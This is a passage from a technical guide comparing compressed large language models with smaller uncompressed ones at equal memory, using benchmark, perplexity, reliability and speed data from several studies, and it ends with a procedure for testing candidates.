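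| 32B at 4 bits | 16 GB | 0.5 GB | 1.1 GB | 17.6 GB |
| 14B at 8 bits | 14 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.7 GB | 14.9 GB |
| 8B at 16 bits | 16 GB | none | 0.6 GB | 16.6 GB |

The 70B model no longer fits. To fit, it would have to average about 1.9 bits per weight, including scales. The 32B model barely fits. If the software keeps the tables that convert between tokens and vectors at 16 bits, the 32B model needs another 2.3 GB and is also too big.

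Measuring peak memory is safer than calculating it. Four-bit weights for an 8B Llama model should take 4 GB, but Gong and colleagues measured a peak of 6.34 GB.

The candidates then have to be tested on the tasks they are meant for, because a 2-bit model can still score well on an easy test. *Bonsai 27B*, an article on the news site Neurohive, reports that a 2-bit version of a 27B model scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, but only 57.5 on the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The figures seem to come from PrismML, which makes a rival low-bit format, so they need an independent check.

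PrismML also ranks models by "intelligence density", which is −log₂(error rate) divided by the model's size in gigabytes. This is a poor guide to choosing a model for a fixed amount of memory. A 2 GB model with a 20% error rate scores 1.16 per GB, and a 4 GB model with a 10% error rate scores 0.83. Both fit in 18 GB, but the 4 GB model makes half as many errors despite its lower score.

### How much damage a larger model can afford

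*UniComp* reports GSM8K maths scores for Qwen3 models that can be grouped into pairs with roughly equal memory. The 4-bit models use GPTQ, and the sizes include only the weights.

| Smaller model at 16 bits | Score | Larger model at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B (1.2 GB) | 41.3% | 1.7B (0.9 GB) | 49.7% |
| 1.7B (3.4 GB) | 69.0% | 8B (4 GB) | 86.7% |
| 4B (8 GB) | 84.5% | 14B (7 GB) | 86.7% |

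The larger model scores higher in every pair. In the first pair, quantization lowered the 1.7B model's score by 19 points and didn't lower the 0.6B model's, but the 1.7B model still scored 8 points higher.

*UniComp* also gives WikiText-2 perplexities. Uncompressed, Llama 3 70B has 2.59 and Llama 3.1 8B has 5.61, so compression can add up to 0.77 nats to the 70B model's loss before the 8B model wins. The compressed 70B models compare with the uncompressed 8B as follows:

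| Version of the 70B model | Weights | Perplexity | Loss increase | Lead over the 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 35 GB | 3.06 | 0.17 nats | 0.61 nats |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 35 GB | 4.71 | 0.60 nats | 0.17 nats |
| Wanda, half pruned | 79 GB | 5.01 | 0.66 nats | 0.11 nats |
| SparseGPT, half pruned | 79 GB | 7.55 | 1.07 nats | −0.30 nats |

GPTQ raised the 8B model's loss by only 0.02 nats, so the 70B model tolerated compression far less well but still performed better. However, the models in each of these pairs use different amounts of memory. The 70B model pruned with SparseGPT performs worse than the 8B model, which takes 16 GB, a fifth as much memory.

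A simple invented example shows why the advantage runs out. Suppose that doubling the parameters lowers the uncompressed loss by 0.10 nats, and that each bit removed multiplies the damage by five, close to the 5.4 in Kumar and colleagues' fitted law. With 16 GB for weights, the options are:

| Bits | Parameters that fit | Uncompressed loss | Damage | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8B | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
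| 8 | 16B | 2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 32B | 2.10 | 0.03 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 43B | 2.06 | 0.15 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 64B | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 gains 0.10 nats and loses 0.03 to compression damage. Going from 4 bits to 2 gains another 0.10 but loses 0.72. The best precision is therefore just before the inflection point, where the damage starts to climb. If heavier training increases the damage, the best precision moves up. If the damage in every row were five times as large, 8 bits would beat 4.

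### The 4-bit result of 2022

*The case for 4-bit precision*, by Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), is the best-known study of this trade-off. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2 models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. They stored the weights in 3 to 8 bits and kept the activations at 16 bits.

"The case for 4-bit precision" plots accuracy on tasks without worked examples against the total number of bits in the model, with a curve for each precision. A 30B model at 8 bits and a 60B model at 4 bits have the same total, so the more accurate one makes better use of that memory. For a fixed total, accuracy improved as precision fell from 16 bits to 4 and got worse at 3, except for BLOOM-176B, which did slightly better at 3 bits.

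Few refinements improved on this, but giving smaller blocks of weights their own scales helped, as did a better number format. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights brings a "4-bit" model to 4.25 bits per weight.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer also point out that the 4-bit rule can fail because models come in only a few sizes. On a 48 GB card, OPT-66B fits at 5 bits (about 41 GB), but a 175B model doesn't fit even at 4 bits (about 88 GB). It then makes sense to run the 66B model at 5 bits, since the spare memory has no better use.

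### Ayadi and colleagues add reliability

The models in that study are old and lightly trained by current standards. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It used six main quantization methods at 2 to 8 bits and evaluated 63 versions in all on 1,000 questions from each of three question-answering sets.

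Accuracy again rose with total bits. At a fixed total, it improved as precision fell to 4 bits, then got worse at 3 and 2. To explain this, the paper measured how far quantization shifted the next-token probabilities of the three smaller models. The shift was small at 4 bits for every size and large at 2 bits. At 3 bits, it was smaller for larger models.

That last result suggests that the best precision for very large models may be below 4 bits. Two other results support this. The 70B model was about as accurate at 3 bits as at 4 on questions with typos and other disturbances, and larger Qwen3 models also did well at 3 bits. Results for BLOOM-176B were an early hint of this in 2022.

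The evidence is thinnest for the 70B model at 2 bits, the candidate that nearly fits in 18 GB. Ayadi and colleagues tested it at that precision only with HQQ and Quanto, not with GPTQ or AQLM. The 2-bit AQLM versions of the smaller models also had extra fine-tuning. A better method might damage the 70B model much less, since the damage to Qwen3 8B at 2 bits varied about fivefold between methods.

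Reliability followed a different pattern from accuracy. The measure was the chance that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reliability peaked for moderately sized models at 4 bits. Under typos, slang and similar disturbances, larger models did worse at 4, 8 and 16 bits. At 2 bits, larger models did better.

Someone who relies on a model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a person might therefore prefer a mid-sized model to the most accurate one. But the peak's position is uncertain, because there were only four Llama sizes, with none between 8B and 70B. Part of the decline could also occur because a larger model gets the easy questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder for any model to recognise.

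### Pruned models against smaller unpruned ones

For a given amount of memory, pruning is much less competitive than quantization. Ayadi and colleagues also tested the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, and neither gave gains like those from 4-bit quantization. Gong and colleagues found that an unpruned 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 6.34 GB of memory and averaged 64.3% over 12 tasks. A version pruned by 30% and kept at 16 bits used 12.08 GB and averaged 49.0%.

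Their main comparison favours a pruned model. They removed 20% of Mistral-Small-24B, gave it recovery training and stored it in 4 bits, then compared it with Mistral-7B at 16 bits.

| | Mistral-Small-24B, compressed | Mistral-7B, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 12.14 GB | 14.16 GB |
| Common sense | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Science | 59.5% | 57.4% |
| Reading | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Knowledge | 45.5% | 44.1% |
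| Average of 12 tasks | 63.5% | 61.8% |

The averages have standard errors of roughly 0.3 points, so the 1.7-point lead is probably real. The lead is weaker evidence that pruning helps, because the two models also differed in precision and in recovery training. Most of the memory saving comes from quantization. At 4 bits, the weights of the unpruned 24-billion-parameter model would take about 12 GB before overheads, so that version would probably have needed about as much memory as Mistral-7B did. It might also have scored higher, since pruning and recovery training had already lowered the average from 66.7% to 64.4% before quantization, whereas quantization alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by less than a point.

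The table below uses their perplexities to compare Llama models at the same precision, 16 bits in the first two rows and 4 bits in the last two. The pruned models have had recovery training.

| Pruned model | Parameters left | Perplexity | Smaller model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 20% removed | 6.6B | 10.0 | 3B | 6.9 |
| 8B, 50% removed | 4.5B | 24.2 | 3B | 6.9 |
| 70B, 20% removed | about 57B | 5.9 | 8B | 6.8 |
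| 70B, 30% removed | about 50B | 6.9 | 8B | 6.8 |

The 3B model has a lower perplexity than a pruned 8B model twice its size. The 70B model beats the 8B with 20% of its parameters removed, but is no better with 30% removed, when it has about six times as many parameters as the 8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text may understate the quality of models whose recovery training used instructions, and the 3B model is a base version while the 8B is instruction-trained. Even so, the differences are large enough to make structured pruning an unattractive first choice.

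### When the models have had different training

The choice of recovery training method can decide a close comparison. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) applies five recovery methods to Llama-2-7B pruned by 25%. Depending on the method, the model's average score over ten tasks ranges from 49.7% to 53.5%. This 3.8-point spread is more than twice the lead of the compressed Mistral model. On MMLU, the model scores 24.6% after standard low-rank training, about the same as random guessing, and 38.5% after the paper's own method.

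A fair test would give the smaller model the same extra training, since some of the gain may come from the training data rather than from repairing compression damage. Mistral-7B had no such training. It was also released in 2023, whereas Mistral-Small-24B is from 2025, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from a better training recipe.

A smaller model can also have the advantage of being newer. In a comparison credited to Ma and colleagues, who described compression collapse as a phase transition, a compressed Llama-2-7B scores 55.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and the newer Llama-3.2-1B scores 45.0. Judging which model makes better use of memory also requires the size of each. At 16 bits per weight, the 1B model takes about 2.5 GB, and the 7B model would have to average 2.9 bits per weight to match it. If the 1B model were also compressed to 4 bits,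 the 7B model would have to average about 0.7.

The models were not trained equally. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training it at length, partly on the predictions of larger models, so it is closer to a compressed large model with extensive retraining than to a small model trained from scratch. The score of 55.0 is also hard to reconcile with *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, where the pruned Llama-2-7B scores only 35.3 to 41.0 on the same test. Milder compression, worked examples in the prompt or a different scoring rule could explain the gap. Until someone repeats the comparison with matched sizes and prompts, it is weak evidence for choosing either kind of model.

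*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that larger models can be compressed further before they collapse because they have "size-dependent redundancy buffers". A 70B model must be compressed to 1.8 bits per weight to match the 16 GB of an uncompressed 8B model, so it can be the better choice at that size only if it hasn't collapsed at that level of compression.

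### Equal bytes do not mean equal speed

The total number of bits in a model's weights is a fair guide to speed when the model writes one text at a time, because the processor has to read all the weights for each new token. Reading 16 GB at 2 trillion bytes per second takes at least 8 milliseconds, whether the 16 GB holds 8 billion 16-bit weights or 32 billion 4-bit weights.

When a model reads a prompt, arithmetic becomes the limit on speed, because the processor can use each weight for many tokens once it has loaded it. Each weight needs about two operations per token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 64 trillion operations in a 32B model and 16 trillion in an 8B one. A processor that performs 300 trillion operations a second would take 0.21 seconds with the 32B model and 0.05 seconds with the 8B one. Serving many users at once also makes arithmetic the limit.

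Ayadi and colleagues report speeds for two pairs of Qwen3 models with nearly equal memory, generating one text at a time:

| Model | Memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8B at 16 bits | 15.5 GB | 9.9 ms |
| 32B at 4 bits | 15.5 GB | 8.7 ms |
| 4B at 8 bits | 4.3 GB | 2.5 ms |
| 8B at 4 bits | 4.0 GB | 3.8 ms |

The larger model is slightly faster in the first pair and about 50% slower in the second.

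Quantization can slow a model down, because the software has to convert the stored weights back before using them. In Gong and colleagues' tests, each generation step of Llama-3.1-8B took 32 ms at 16 bits, 133 ms at 8 bits and 48 ms at 4 bits. Ayadi and colleagues used the same quantization library and type of processor, but found that quantization made Qwen3 8B faster, from 9.9 ms at 16 bits to 5.8 ms at 8 bits and 3.8 ms at 4 bits. Gong and colleagues' throughput suggests that they generated about 16 texts at once, which may explain part of the difference.

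Structured pruning speeds up prompt processing more than text generation. In the same tests, the 8B model processed prompts 38% faster after 40% of it was removed, but the time per generation step was almost unchanged.

### The order of tests and when to stop

1. Fix the memory budget, the longest text, the number of simultaneous users and the slowest acceptable speed. Choose the tasks, and set aside at least 1,000 questions.
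2. Load each candidate and measure its peak memory and speed at those settings. Drop any that fail.
3. Start with the largest model that fits at 4 bits. In the 18 GB example, this is the 32B model.
4. Compare it with the next smaller model at 8 bits, and with the best recent small model at 16, whatever family it comes from.
5. Try the next larger model at 3 bits, with a method that uses calibration data. Go on to 2 bits only if 3 bits wins.
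6. Test pruning last, and only if quantization alone can't meet the memory or speed limit. Give the smaller rival the same recovery training. If a candidate combines methods, Gupta proposes reducing rank first, then pruning, then quantizing.

All candidates should answer the same questions, so that the tester can count the questions that only one of two models gets right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the first model is right on 120 that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 80 that the first gets wrong. The first leads by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about √200 / 1,000, or 1.4 points. A lead of twice the standard error is a reasonable minimum for preferring one model.

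The tester can stop moving to larger models at lower precision when the next candidate fails to beat the current best by the required minimum, even with a second quantization method. Trying a second method reduces the risk of rejecting a good model because the first method was poor. Going further is unlikely to help, because each bit removed multiplies the damage from quantization, while the extra parameters improve the model only slightly. If two candidates are tied, the faster one is the better choice.
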